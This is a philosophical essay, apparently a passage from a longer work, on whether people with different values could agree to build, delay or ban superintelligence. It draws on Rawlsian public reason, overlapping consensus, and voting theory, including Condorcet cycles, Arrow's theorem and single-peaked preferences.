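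Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk in different directions are still close together after 10 metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. If each step went in a random direction instead, the typical gap would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so reflecting for a hundred times as long would leave people about ten times as far apart. On this view, people agree as much as they do partly because they have not reflected for long, and partly because they still face social penalties for unusual moral views. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same destination, which realists deny. It also leaves out people arguing with each other as they reflect.

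Antirealists deny that any moral truths hold regardless of what people think. Many of them still believe that people can be wrong about what to value, because someone's idealized self might disagree with their present self. On that view, two people could each reflect perfectly and still disagree. Even if both became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, they would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how far to trust their intuitions, how much to value consistency and how far to move from their original values. Researchers at Forethought think that shared human nature is much too weak to produce agreement on all this. They therefore doubt the popular view that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens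 or AIs, because they think humans would converge only if something drew many kinds of minds towards the same values.

The philosopher Sharon Street has defended a similar antirealism. On her view, people's reasons depend on what follows from the values they already have, so someone with monstrous values could be fully informed and perfectly consistent. She also thinks natural selection strongly influenced what humans value, for example the survival of their children. This common origin is a good reason to expect some agreement among humans, but a weaker reason to expect agreement about digital minds or giving up control of the future, which our ancestors never faced.

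It may be unclear what even one person's idealized values are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to using idealized values as a guide, points out that somebody has to choose the procedure for finding them. People might choose badly if they rely on their present values, and they can't rely on their idealized values without already having a procedure for finding those.

Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the book may consider it brainwashing, but would consider it an education after reading it. Idealized reflection could therefore end in altruism or egoism depending on whether it includes reading the novel, and facts and logic don't determine which is right.

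In August 2026 a commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* argued that the order of learning matters too. Everything people learn affects how they understand what comes next, so a person who studied Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy might end up with different values from someone who did the reverse. Similarly, a war or a popular religious movement early in a whole society's reflection might influence everything that followed.

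Dai's list of human flaws in the original post suggests that real reflection would fall well short of the ideal. He argues that people are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, and that morality in practice is largely a status game that discourages careful thought. Flattery, hero worship and plausible-sounding ideologies easily mislead people. Many also want power and rank, which they can only have at the expense of others. Those desires would still prevent agreement even if values converged perfectly, because two people who both want to be the most powerful person in the world can't both get what they want.

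Dai fears that a society with these flaws could get permanently stuck early on in a way of thinking that leads to the wrong values. He therefore doubts that humanity could be secure before it had largely corrected them, whereas Ord wants security first. Ord is otherwise sympathetic and regards repairing such flaws as part of the long reflection, though he isn't sure what it would mean to say that humans are bad at philosophy. He also expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. The history of slavery only partly supports this expectation, since slavery lasted for thousands of years before most societies abolished it.

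### How much convergence a verdict needs

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it, accurately enough to achieve most of the value the future could contain. They think only a narrow range of futures would meet this standard, so even small differences in values could greatly reduce the future's value. They are more hopeful about compromise between groups with different values. Partly for this reason, MacAskill now estimates that the future, if humanity survives, will be worth 5% to 10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%.

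Choosing one of the four options doesn't require people to agree on the best possible civilisation, and they can support the same option for different reasons. A simple model shows which values still matter. Suppose someone is comparing building superintelligence now with continuing to wait. Let G be how much better than waiting they think building would be if it goes well, L how much worse it would be if it goes badly, and p the probability that it goes badly. If they care only about the expected outcome, they should favour building when

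(1 − p)G > pL, or equivalently p < G/(G + L).

Someone who thinks the gain and the loss from superintelligence would be equally large should build it if the risk of the loss is below 50%, while someone who thinks the loss would be 99 times as large should build it only if the risk is below 1%. Evidence that the risk was 0.1%, or 70%, would lead both to the same decision without changing either one's values. But they would disagree if the risk was 5%, AI researchers' median estimate in 2023.

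The most important values are therefore those that affect the ratio of G to L, such as how much people care about future generations. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a lot to gain from building soon, because a superintelligence might cure diseases that would otherwise kill them. Someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live loses little if humanity waits a few centuries, but almost everything if it dies out. These two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about how soon to build.

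Another is whether human self-government matters for its own sake. For people who think it does, G may be zero or negative, and then no reduction in risk will persuade them to build. Nor will it persuade people who think that nobody may impose such a risk on others without their consent, an objection the model leaves out. Some of the 30% of Americans who told Bryson Gillette that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI may hold views like these. Others may only doubt that it could be made safe, and good evidence could change their minds. Reflection would not have to convert everyone who objects on principle, as long as those who still object are few enough to be outvoted or are willing to accept defeat.

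Agreeing to wait would also be easier than agreeing to build. People with incompatible ideals can all agree not to rush, but before building they would have to agree on the superintelligence's aims, and anyone who thought those aims would rule out their own ideal future would have reason to object. A superintelligence that kept humanity's long-term choices open might avoid some of these objections, but only if people trusted it to do so. Carlsmith similarly doubts that his possible idealized selves would all choose the same future, but he expects nearly all of them to reject some futures, such as one devoted to torturing cats.

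### Whether people would accept the result

Even if everyone's idealized selves agreed, actual people might not care. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would spend the money on something else, perhaps because you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests above a stranger's. Most people would buy the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would find such reflection senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or regard their idealized self as an unpleasant stranger. Some would accept only reflection that could not question their religion or politics.

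Explaining the arguments might not help much. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. People might also avoid arguments that would require them to make sacrifices, just as many avoid lectures about giving to charity.

Yudkowsky used the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain someone's idealized wishes to their present self. The person would readily agree with wishes at a short distance but find those at a long distance incomprehensible. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the outcome before the AI acted, but he worried about giving the past a veto over the future, since many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000. He didn't think idealized wishes had authority over actual people, and wrote that he would be under no obligation to change his own opinions if they differed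 from humanity's.

One way around this is to agree on the method before anyone knows the result. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree that experiments should settle it. People who disagree about superintelligence could likewise promise to accept the result of a fair process of reflection. But each side may make the promise because it expects to win, and without an independent measurement, the losers could always say that the process had gone wrong.

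Ord's long reflection has an advantage here because it would happen to real people. Its participants would end up holding its conclusions themselves rather than taking them from a hypothetical self. But the people who began it would be long dead, and they might have regarded the new values as a disaster. The commenter who raised the problem of order on *The Long (Self-)Correction* tentatively suggested limiting future changes to ones compatible with the values of 2026. The commenter reasoned that if almost everyone later adopted values that people in 2026 would hate, some fanatical ideology had probably taken over, but admitted that earlier civilisations with the same rule would probably have made wives obey their husbands for ever. To end the reflection, people would have to decide whether their values had improved or merely changed, and they would have only their new values to judge by.

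## Agreeing on a policy without sharing values

People don't need to share values to agree on what to do. A pacifist who thinks all killing is wrong and a general who expects his army to lose can oppose the same war. If enough people could agree about superintelligence in this way, humanity could reach a verdict without its values ever converging. Rawls spent much of his later career studying this kind of agreement and what makes it more than a truce.

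### Overlapping consensus and truces

Rawls thought that people in a free society would always hold conflicting religions and philosophies. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he argued that only an oppressive state could make everyone accept the same one. He hoped that people could still reach an overlapping consensus, in which they support the same policy or principle for different moral reasons. In his main example, three people support the basic liberties of a democracy. One has a religious faith that teaches toleration. Another follows Kant or Mill and values autonomy or individuality. The third has no wider theory but thinks that political values such as liberty normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

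A truce, which Rawls called a *modus vivendi*, can look like principled agreement from the outside. Two hostile states keep a treaty only as long as neither would gain by breaking it. Rawls's test is whether each side would still support the arrangement if that side became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed this test, because both believed that rulers had a duty to suppress heresy, so toleration could last only while neither side was able to win.

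Rawls's test also applies to a ban on superintelligence. If the United States and China both stopped because each feared losing a race, a country that gained a secure lead would have a reason to start again. It would not gain that reason if both had stopped because they thought nobody may impose such a risk on humanity. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a democracy rather than single policies, so this stretches his idea. But superintelligence could change who governs, which makes a ban closer to a constitutional question than most technology policy is.

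### Public reason

Public reason, which Rawls developed in *Political Liberalism* (1993), is about how people with different outlooks should justify rules to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that the rules must be justifiable to everyone they bind. This doesn't require everyone's actual consent, since Rawls counts only reasonable people. Such people offer fair terms, keep to them if others do, and accept that careful thinkers will disagree about religion and philosophy. On fundamental questions, they should argue from values that other reasonable people share, such as equal liberty, rather than from scripture or a disputed moral theory.

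Other philosophers, including Gerald Gaus, think it is enough for each person to have a sufficient reason of their own. This "convergence" view better fits a ban that people support on different moral grounds. Critics reply that shared reasons give people assurance about how others will act. If you support a ban because of your religion and your neighbour supports it because of a calculation, neither of you can easily predict what the other will do when the facts change.

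Rawls also thought that agreeing on principles was worthless without agreeing on how to assess evidence. He wanted people to rely on common sense and uncontroversial science. The *Statement on Superintelligence* similarly makes broad scientific consensus a condition for lifting its prohibition. Rawls's rule would prevent a government from declaring superintelligence safe on the basis of a disputed theory. But claims that it would be catastrophic are disputed too, so supporters of a ban might have to argue that nobody should build a machine while scientists disagree about whether it would kill everyone.

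On one common view, public reason governs coercion, so supporters of a ban would have to justify it to the developers it would coerce. But building superintelligence would expose everyone else to a risk they had not accepted, so developers might owe them a justification. If neither side could justify itself to the other, developers would be free to build only if the burden of justification fell on the ban's supporters.

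### Agreement between states

Rawls extended his theory to international relations in *The Law of Peoples*, a 1993 lecture that he later expanded into a book. He imagined representatives of liberal democracies choosing fair principles for dealing with each other, and argued that representatives of "decent hierarchical peoples" would accept the same principles. These peoples are not democracies, but they are peaceful, consult their members and respect basic human rights. The principles protect the independence of peoples who honour a limited set of human rights.

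This changes which arguments for a ban are available. Within a democracy, people can argue that every citizen has an equal right to a say in something so important. A decent hierarchical people would not accept that premise, but it could accept that one country's superintelligence might end everyone else's independence. The drawback is that the argument largely leaves out individuals, since a government could agree to a ban, or to lifting one, on behalf of people who never had a vote. Rawls's argument is also about idealised representatives. Tushnet points out in *The Law of Peoples*, a review essay on Rawls's book, that Rawls makes no claims about what actual people would choose. His theory therefore can't show that Washington or Beijing would sign a ban, even though it might show that a ban is fair.

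### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks people often do better by leaving their deepest reasons out of a shared decision. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how judges agree on the result of a case and a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more specific. His later *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) adds the opposite case, in which people agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" but disagree about what it covers. He considers such agreements crucial to making constitutions.

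The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the best-known international example. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. V. Bradley Lewis recounts that when someone asked the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain how people with such different outlooks had agreed on a list of rights, he replied that they could agree "provided no one asks us why".

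Maritain was not one of the drafters, however. Samuel Moyn, in *On the champions of human rights*, says Maritain wasn't directly involved in making the Declaration, and Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, calls his role in the drafting marginal. Maritain promoted a separate project by UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to find the philosophical basis of human rights.

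The anthropologist Mark Goodale describes that project in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). In 1947 UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires and received about 60 replies. The respondents didn't all agree even on the rights. The art historian Herbert Read wrote that rights and freedoms didn't seem to him to exist on a universal scale. UNESCO sent its conclusions to the Commission on Human Rights, but most members had apparently never heard of the survey. The commission voted 8 to 4 not to distribute the report or use it in drafting the Declaration.

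The Declaration is still good evidence that governments can adopt a common text without a common philosophy. But it was not legally binding, and the UN did not turn it into treaties until 1966. There were two treaties because governments disagreed about how to treat economic rights. A ban on superintelligence would have to bind both China and the United States, but China has never ratified the treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States has never ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

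In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, drew on Rawls to argue that people should look for fair principles for AI that those with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than for the true moral theory. Human rights are one of his candidates. Gabriel was writing about how AI should behave, not whether to build it, but the two questions are connected because people are unlikely to agree to build a superintelligence without agreeing on its aims. If nearly everyone could accept a superintelligence that respected human rights, that would remove an obstacle, but it would not reassure anyone who objects to creating such minds at all.

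*Justice After Identity* (2026) also treats alignment as a question of justified governance. On this view, people's preferences are evidence about what AI should do but not the final standard, so a large majority in favour of building superintelligence would not by itself justify the decision to those who opposed it.

### Four supporters of a conditional ban

People with very different values could sign a treaty that prohibits superintelligence until the public clearly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers can control it.

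A utilitarian might reason that extinction would destroy all future happiness, while a delay of a few decades would lose comparatively little of it. A religious traditionalist might believe that humans have no right to create minds greater than their own, and accept the conditions in order to gain allies. A liberal individualist might say that no company may endanger other people without their consent, or hold power over them that they can't challenge. A state concerned with its sovereignty might fear being coerced by a rival's superintelligence.

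Suppose a scientific panel announces that superintelligence can be controlled, and polls show that 70% of people want it. The utilitarian would probably want to build it at once, because each year of delay means more deaths and less happiness. But the utilitarian might have wanted to build it even if most people had opposed it. Rawls similarly doubted that utilitarians could be relied on to support basic liberties, since suppressing some people's liberty might sometimes maximise welfare.

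The traditionalist would still object, for reasons that never had to do with the safety question the panel answered. The liberal would ask what happens to the 30% who have not consented, and who will control the system. The state would ask who gets to build it first. It might welcome the announcement if its own companies were ahead and dispute the panel's findings if they were not. The state had supported the policy only as a truce, while the other two had moral reasons that happened to support the same policy for a time.

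The treaty therefore only partly passes Rawls's test. The traditionalist would keep the ban even after gaining power, and the liberal might keep it until people had consented. But the four agreed on a policy for the present, while Rawls wanted agreement on principles that would last for generations.

Of the other options, building now could appeal to a utilitarian who thinks the risk is small, a liberal who puts freedom of research first, and a state that expects to win, but the traditionalist has no reason to accept it. All four could accept a fixed delay without agreeing on any conditions, though the traditionalist would see it as only postponing defeat and the state would worry about rivals preparing for its end. A permanent ban suits the traditionalist. The liberal might support it to protect human self-government, and the state might too if it trusted every rival to comply forever. The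 utilitarian would resist a ban unless the risk could never fall far enough to justify building.

### Whether "not yet" is easier to agree on

A simple model shows when it is easier to agree on "not yet" than on "yes" or "never". Suppose each person has a highest acceptable risk, r, and everyone agrees on the actual risk, p. People want to build if p is no higher than r and otherwise want to wait. Those who would never build, whatever the risk, are assigned an r of zero. As long as there is some risk, everyone who says "never" prefers waiting to building now, and so does everyone whose r is above zero but below p. Support for "not yet" is therefore at least as large as support for "never".

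Whether "not yet" is easier to agree on than "yes" depends on the risk. Suppose 30% of people would never build, 40% would accept a risk of up to 1%, and 30% would accept up to 10%. If the risk is 5%, 70% want to wait. If it falls to 0.5%, 70% want to build. Everyone would agree to wait at a risk of 20%, but no amount of safety research would produce a unanimous "yes", because 30% would never build at any risk.

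The claim therefore holds as long as most people think the danger is too great to accept, as most Americans currently seem to. It is less secure than the model suggests, because waiting also does harm. Someone with a fatal disease that a superintelligence might cure may die before one is built. Adding conditions can also lose support, as the Statement's condition for lifting the prohibition lost Dean Ball's. Some traditionalists might also refuse to sign anything that treats building superintelligence as acceptable in principle.

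### What shared reasons leave out

Public reason could be unfair to the traditionalist. If people may argue only from shared values, the belief that only God should create minds can't count for much, even though it may be the traditionalist's whole objection. Rawls allowed religious arguments in politics as long as people also offered public ones in due course. The traditionalist could argue from human dignity instead, but that might leave out what matters most to them.

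Defenders reply that the rule applies equally to secular theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls's account treats utilitarianism as non-public too. The rule would therefore exclude the utilitarian argument for building superintelligence as well as the traditionalist's argument against it. The convergence view would admit both arguments, but if building requires a justification that everyone has sufficient reason to accept, one reasonable religious objection might be enough to block it.

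Another objection is that people disagree about justice as much as they do about religion, so excluding only religious disputes seems arbitrary. The philosopher Jonathan Quong replies that people who disagree about justice still have some common ground, such as a belief in freedom and equality, while people who disagree about religion may have none. His reply works for a dispute about how much risk a company may impose on the public, but less well for one about digital minds, which one side sees as future citizens with rights and the other sees as machines. Even if both sides think pointless suffering is wrong, they can still disagree about what can suffer.

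In such cases public reason may provide no answer. Some of its defenders suggest putting off the decision, finding a compromise or even choosing at random. Delay would be neutral in many disputes, but delaying a decision on superintelligence would give one side what it wants for as long as the delay lasts.

Vague wording raises a different problem, since people can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), which is mainly about how AI assistants should handle disagreement, draws on Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and the later Rawls for the principle that real conflicts of value should be visible rather than smoothed over. Sunstein's work suggests the reply that people who insisted on settling every conflict would never have a constitution. Judges can decide what a vague phrase means case by case and correct their mistakes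 later.

A decision to build superintelligence might be impossible to correct, so it is much safer to be vague about the reasons for a ban than about the conditions for lifting it. The four signatories don't need to agree on why they support the ban, but they need to know who will judge whether superintelligence is safe, by what tests, and how much public support is enough. Settling those details early might lose some signatures. But if they were left until someone claimed the conditions had been met, each side would negotiate them already knowing which answer it needed.

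### Consent to a system nobody can follow

Even a precise agreement to build might not be enough if the superintelligence had authority over people. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (April 2026), Tony Rost argued that theories of legitimate government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled think in roughly similar ways. Public reason depends on this comparability because citizens can't judge whether a justification is acceptable if they can't follow it.

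Rost considers a favourable case in which a superintelligence tries to do its job and has authority over one limited area, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions must periodically reauthorise its role and can suspend or dissolve it. Rost tests this arrangement for legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limits on its scope and resilience. It fails on four of the six for reasons to do with the difference in ability between humans and the superintelligence or the basic design, rather than current technology. Better institutions might fix the problems with scope and resilience, but legitimacy and freedom from domination would need new political theory.

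The argument depends on distinguishing opacity from incomprehensibility. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, although its developer kept its workings secret. COMPAS was opaque, but people could have understood it if the developer had disclosed how it worked. People might have full access to a superintelligence's reasoning and still be unable to follow it.

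Rost thinks this is the likely case, because a system restricted to reasoning that humans can follow would lose its advantage. That may be too strong, since a solution can be much easier to check than to find. A superintelligence might discover a policy through reasoning nobody understands and then justify it in a way people can follow. But most policies involve predictions and values that nobody can check like a proof. Rost accepts that if opacity turned out to be the only problem, engineers could in principle solve it.

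People could also judge a superintelligence by its results, as they judge a central bank by inflation, without needing to understand its reasoning. Rost draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz for this idea. Raz thought an authority could be legitimate if following it helped people do what they already had reason to do. But a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it might be able to influence the measures people used to judge it.

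Rost's criteria come from democratic theory, so one could object that any system much cleverer than the citizens it governs was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the criteria give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability. This shows that the criteria can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligence could ever have passed. Rost's other reply is more convincing. Rost openly admits the democratic commitments and asks, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the system or with the theory. Someone who cares only about good outcomes could still accept the whole analysis and want the superintelligence to govern.

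For everyone else, the analysis implies that consent given beforehand has limits. People could understand and debate the terms of a handover beforehand, just as a patient can consent to an operation without understanding surgery. But the patient can judge the result afterwards, ask another surgeon to review it and refuse the next operation. If people could no longer judge how well a superintelligence was governing, their votes to reauthorise it would mean little, and their original consent would in practice be permanent. Rost suggests limiting any such system to areas where people can assess the results, and having several systems check each other.

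Agreeing to give the system a limited role might not keep that role limited either. Rost describes how legislatures could hand it one area after another because it had done well in the last. Voters could approve each step without having agreed to hand over all of those areas.

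## Combining rankings of the four options

People can approve every step of a process and still end up with a result they all like less than another they could have had. This can happen in an ordinary vote and in a gradual handover to a machine. If the world voted on the four options, the result could depend on the order of the votes or the counting method, even if everyone voted honestly and knew exactly what they wanted.

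### A majority cycle

Suppose the world's voters fall into three blocs.

| Bloc | Share | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | build | conditional | delay | never |
| 2 | 33% | conditional | delay | never | build |
| 3 | 32% | never | build | conditional | delay |

Bloc 1 is optimistic and wants to wait as little as possible. Bloc 2 wants superintelligence once it is safe, but would rather give it up than rush. Bloc 3 opposes superintelligence altogether, but most fears that a few powerful states will control it. It expects those states to write conditions that suit themselves, or to use a fixed delay to get ahead. If superintelligence is coming anyway, bloc 3 would rather let everyone build it.

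When the options are compared two at a time, build beats conditional by 67 to 33, because blocs 1 and 3 both prefer it. Conditional beats delay by 100 to 0, delay beats never by 68 to 32, and never beats build by 65 to 35. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever option the world adopts, at least 65% of people would prefer another.

Suppose a conference holds a series of votes in which the winner of each faces the next option. Build beats conditional in the first vote, never then beats build, and delay beats never. The conference adopts a fixed delay, although every voter in the world prefers the conditional option to it. The conference did not vote between those two because conditional had already lost to build.

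Other voting orders give other results. If the conference starts with delay against never, then brings in conditional and then build, build wins. If it starts with conditional against delay, then brings in build and then never, it adopts a permanent ban. If it starts with build against never, then brings in delay and then conditional, conditional wins. A chair who knew the rankings could get any of the four results within the rules by choosing the order of votes.

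Voters who foresee this may stop voting honestly. In the conference's original order, bloc 3 could work out that if never beats build in the second vote, never will lose to delay in the third, and delay is bloc 3's last choice. Bloc 3 would do better to vote for build in the second vote, even though never is its first choice. Build would then win both remaining votes by 67 to 33, changing the result from a fixed delay to building at once.

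Voting on all four options at once avoids the problem of order, but the result depends on how the votes are counted. If people vote only for their first choice, build wins with 35%, even though 65% rank never above build. Build also wins under ranked-choice voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. The Borda count gives an option four points for each first place, three for each second, two for each third and one for each last. For every 100 voters, conditional gets 301 points, build 269, never 229 and delay 201, so conditional wins. Supporters of build and supporters of conditional could therefore each cite a respectable method under which their option won.

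### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method of combining rankings could avoid such trouble. He considered functions that take a ranking from each of a finite number of people and produce a preference for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that such a function might have to meet:

- Unrestricted domain: it gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
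- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever anyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's preference between x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

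Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no function meets all five conditions. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) explains that his theorem formally generalises Condorcet's cycle.

Majority voting between pairs fails the second condition, as the example of the three blocs shows. The Borda count always produces a ranking but fails the fifth. If bloc 1 moves "conditional" from second place to last and keeps the other three options in the same order, "conditional" falls to 231 points, "never" rises to 264, and "build" wins with its original 269. The group's preference between "build" and "conditional" has reversed, even though nobody has changed which of the two they prefer.

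The philosopher Allan Gibbard examined a weaker requirement than a full ranking, under which the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be. The only functions left give power to an oligarchy, a group whose members can impose whatever they unanimously prefer and can each block anything they oppose. If all three blocs in the example belonged to the oligarchy, they could agree only that conditional is better than delay, so build, conditional and never would all remain.

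### Strategic voting

Bloc 1 has a good reason to submit that altered Borda ranking even if it doesn't reflect the bloc's real views, since "build" is its first choice. But if bloc 2 suspected this, it could move "never" up to second place, and "never" would win with 297 points. Bloc 2 prefers that result to "build", but it is the worst possible result for bloc 1.

Changing the method can't entirely remove this temptation. Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* states the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies to any rule that accepts every possible ranking of three or more options and always picks exactly one winner without using chance. Every such rule has at least one of three faults: the same voter's favourite always wins, some option can never win, or a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

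Using chance can help, but it has serious drawbacks. Gibbard later proved that any rule that uses chance and never rewards dishonesty must be equivalent to choosing at random among rules where at most one person's vote affects the result and rules where at most two options can win. Drawing one ballot at random from the three blocs would be simple and would not reward dishonesty, but it would give the world a 35% chance of building superintelligence immediately and a 32% chance of never building it.

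Strategic voting is often hard in practice, but it may be easier for governments ranking four options. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that American ranked-choice elections resisted it fairly well. Computer scientists have also hoped that finding the best false vote would take too much computation. Conitzer and Walsh report that it does in the worst case for several methods, including ranked-choice voting, but those results depend on having many options. Four options allow only 24 rankings without ties, and a government could try them all. Governments also tend to know more about each other's positions than voters in a large election know about other voters' positions.

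Neither theorem shows that people can't reach a decision. Arrow's conditions require a consistent ranking in every possible case, while the world needs one winner in one case. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that always pick a winner, so it could hardly show that there won't be one. The difficulty is getting people to treat a verdict as settling the matter when the losers might be able to point to another reasonable method under which they would have won. Agreeing on the method in advance would help, but each side may already know from opinion polls which method suits it.

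### Grading the options

In Arrow's framework, voters rank the options but can't say how good each one is. Suppose voters instead give each option one of five grades, and the option with the highest median grade wins. The median is the middle grade when all of an option's grades are put in order. The three blocs might grade the options as follows without changing their rankings.

| Option | Bloc 1 (35%) | Bloc 2 (33%) | Bloc 3 (32%) | Median |
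|---|---|---|---|---|
| build | excellent | terrible | acceptable | acceptable |
| conditional | good | excellent | poor | good |
| delay | acceptable | good | terrible | acceptable |
| never | terrible | poor | excellent | poor |

The conditional option wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that with an odd number of voters, median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Late in life, Arrow accepted that his theorem didn't cover this way of voting.

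This method avoids Arrow's theorem but doesn't remove the cycle. Two thirds of the voters prefer build to the winner and could demand a direct vote between the two. The method also assumes that people mean similar things by the same grade. If one person calls a 1% risk of extinction "acceptable" and another uses the word only for risks below one in a million, their grades may give no more information than their rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's would then apply. A worldwide vote would also require translating the grades into hundreds of languages.

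Grades don't prevent strategic voting either. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proved a more general theorem about decision procedures of any form, and Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* confirms that it covers votes by grade. Approval voting, in which people tick every option they find acceptable, shows the problem most clearly. If each bloc ticks its top two, conditional gets 68% and build 67%. If bloc 1 then ticks only build, conditional drops to 33% and build wins.

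### Single-peaked rankings and the median voter

The cycle disappears if bloc 3 keeps its first choice but reorders the other three options. The options can be placed on a line from least to most cautious: build, conditional, delay, never. A ranking is single-peaked along this line if options rank lower the further they are from the favourite in either direction. Blocs 1 and 2 have single-peaked rankings, but bloc 3 does not, because its second choice is at the opposite end of the line from its first.

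No other line would work. On a line that works, no bloc ranks the middle one of any three options last of the three. But among "build", "conditional" and "never", bloc 1 ranks "never" last, bloc 2 ranks "build" last and bloc 3 ranks "conditional" last, so none of them can go in the middle.

Suppose bloc 3 decides that caution matters more than who is in control, and its ranking from first to last becomes never, delay, conditional, build. Conditional now beats build by 65 to 35, and beats both delay and never by 68 to 32. This makes it a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every rival in a direct vote. If people vote honestly, a chair can no longer change the result by changing the order of the votes.

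The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this always happens when the number of voters is odd and their rankings are all single-peaked along the same line. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking, and the winner is the favourite of the median voter, the one whose favourite is in the middle when all the voters' favourites are put in order along the line. In the example, 35% want to build and 32% want never to build, so the median voter is in bloc 2. Black's result doesn't contradict Arrow's, because Black dropped the condition that the method must handle every possible combination of rankings.

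Single-peaked rankings also get round the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose everyone names a favourite and the median wins. Someone who wants more caution than the median can't move the result their way by exaggerating, because they already count as one vote on that side. Pretending to want less caution could only move it away from what they want. But organisers can't make people's rankings single-peaked. Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting ballots that aren't single-peaked would just force people with other rankings to submit false ones.

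Conditional can beat every rival even if some voters don't fit the line. If only some of bloc 3 adopts the new ranking, conditional wins as long as fewer than 15% of all voters hold the old one. Voters also don't have to agree on what to do. In both versions of the example, 35% want to build, 33% want conditions and 32% want a permanent ban, but in the second version they agree on what the choice is mainly about.

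### Whether deliberation helps

Discussion might produce this kind of agreement. For instance, people deciding how to generate electricity might come to agree that coal, gas and wind lie in that order on a scale from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean, even if they still disagree about which to choose.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea with nine of Fishkin's deliberative polls. Participants ranked three to five options on each of thirteen issues before and after discussion. Most of the issues were about electricity in Texas, and the others were Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, and an airport and the sharing of tax revenue in New Haven, Connecticut. For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most people and measured the share whose rankings were single-peaked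 along it. In the example with the cycle, that share is 68%.

The share rose by 10 percentage points on average. That would take the example to 78%, still below the 85% it must exceed to end the cycle. The largest rise, 28 points on revenue sharing in New Haven (from 52% to 80%), would have been enough. Agreement on first choices rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average, so participants didn't simply come to want the same things.

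The rise depended on how much public attention an issue had already received. It averaged 14 points on the seven obscure issues and 12 on three that were somewhat better known, but the share did not rise on the three most prominent ones, the airport, the monarchy and the Australian head of state. Part of this difference may be because those three had only three options each, which leaves less room for improvement. The rise was larger throughout among participants who ended up knowing more, averaging 15 points compared with 5 for the rest. On the prominent issues, the share rose by 8 points among the better informed and fell by 11 among the others.

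Superintelligence will probably be a prominent issue by the time anyone holds a worldwide vote on it. The study suggests that discussion would still help people who learned a lot from it, but might confuse the rest. The study can't show that deliberation removes cycles in a group's majority preferences, because every issue had a Condorcet winner both before and after deliberation.

However, the winner changed on eight issues, including the Australian one, where participants switched from preferring a directly elected president to one appointed by parliament. People from the original sample who hadn't attended still preferred direct election, as did a new national sample soon after the referendum. A world assembly on superintelligence could similarly reach a clear verdict that differed from an equally clear preference among people outside it.

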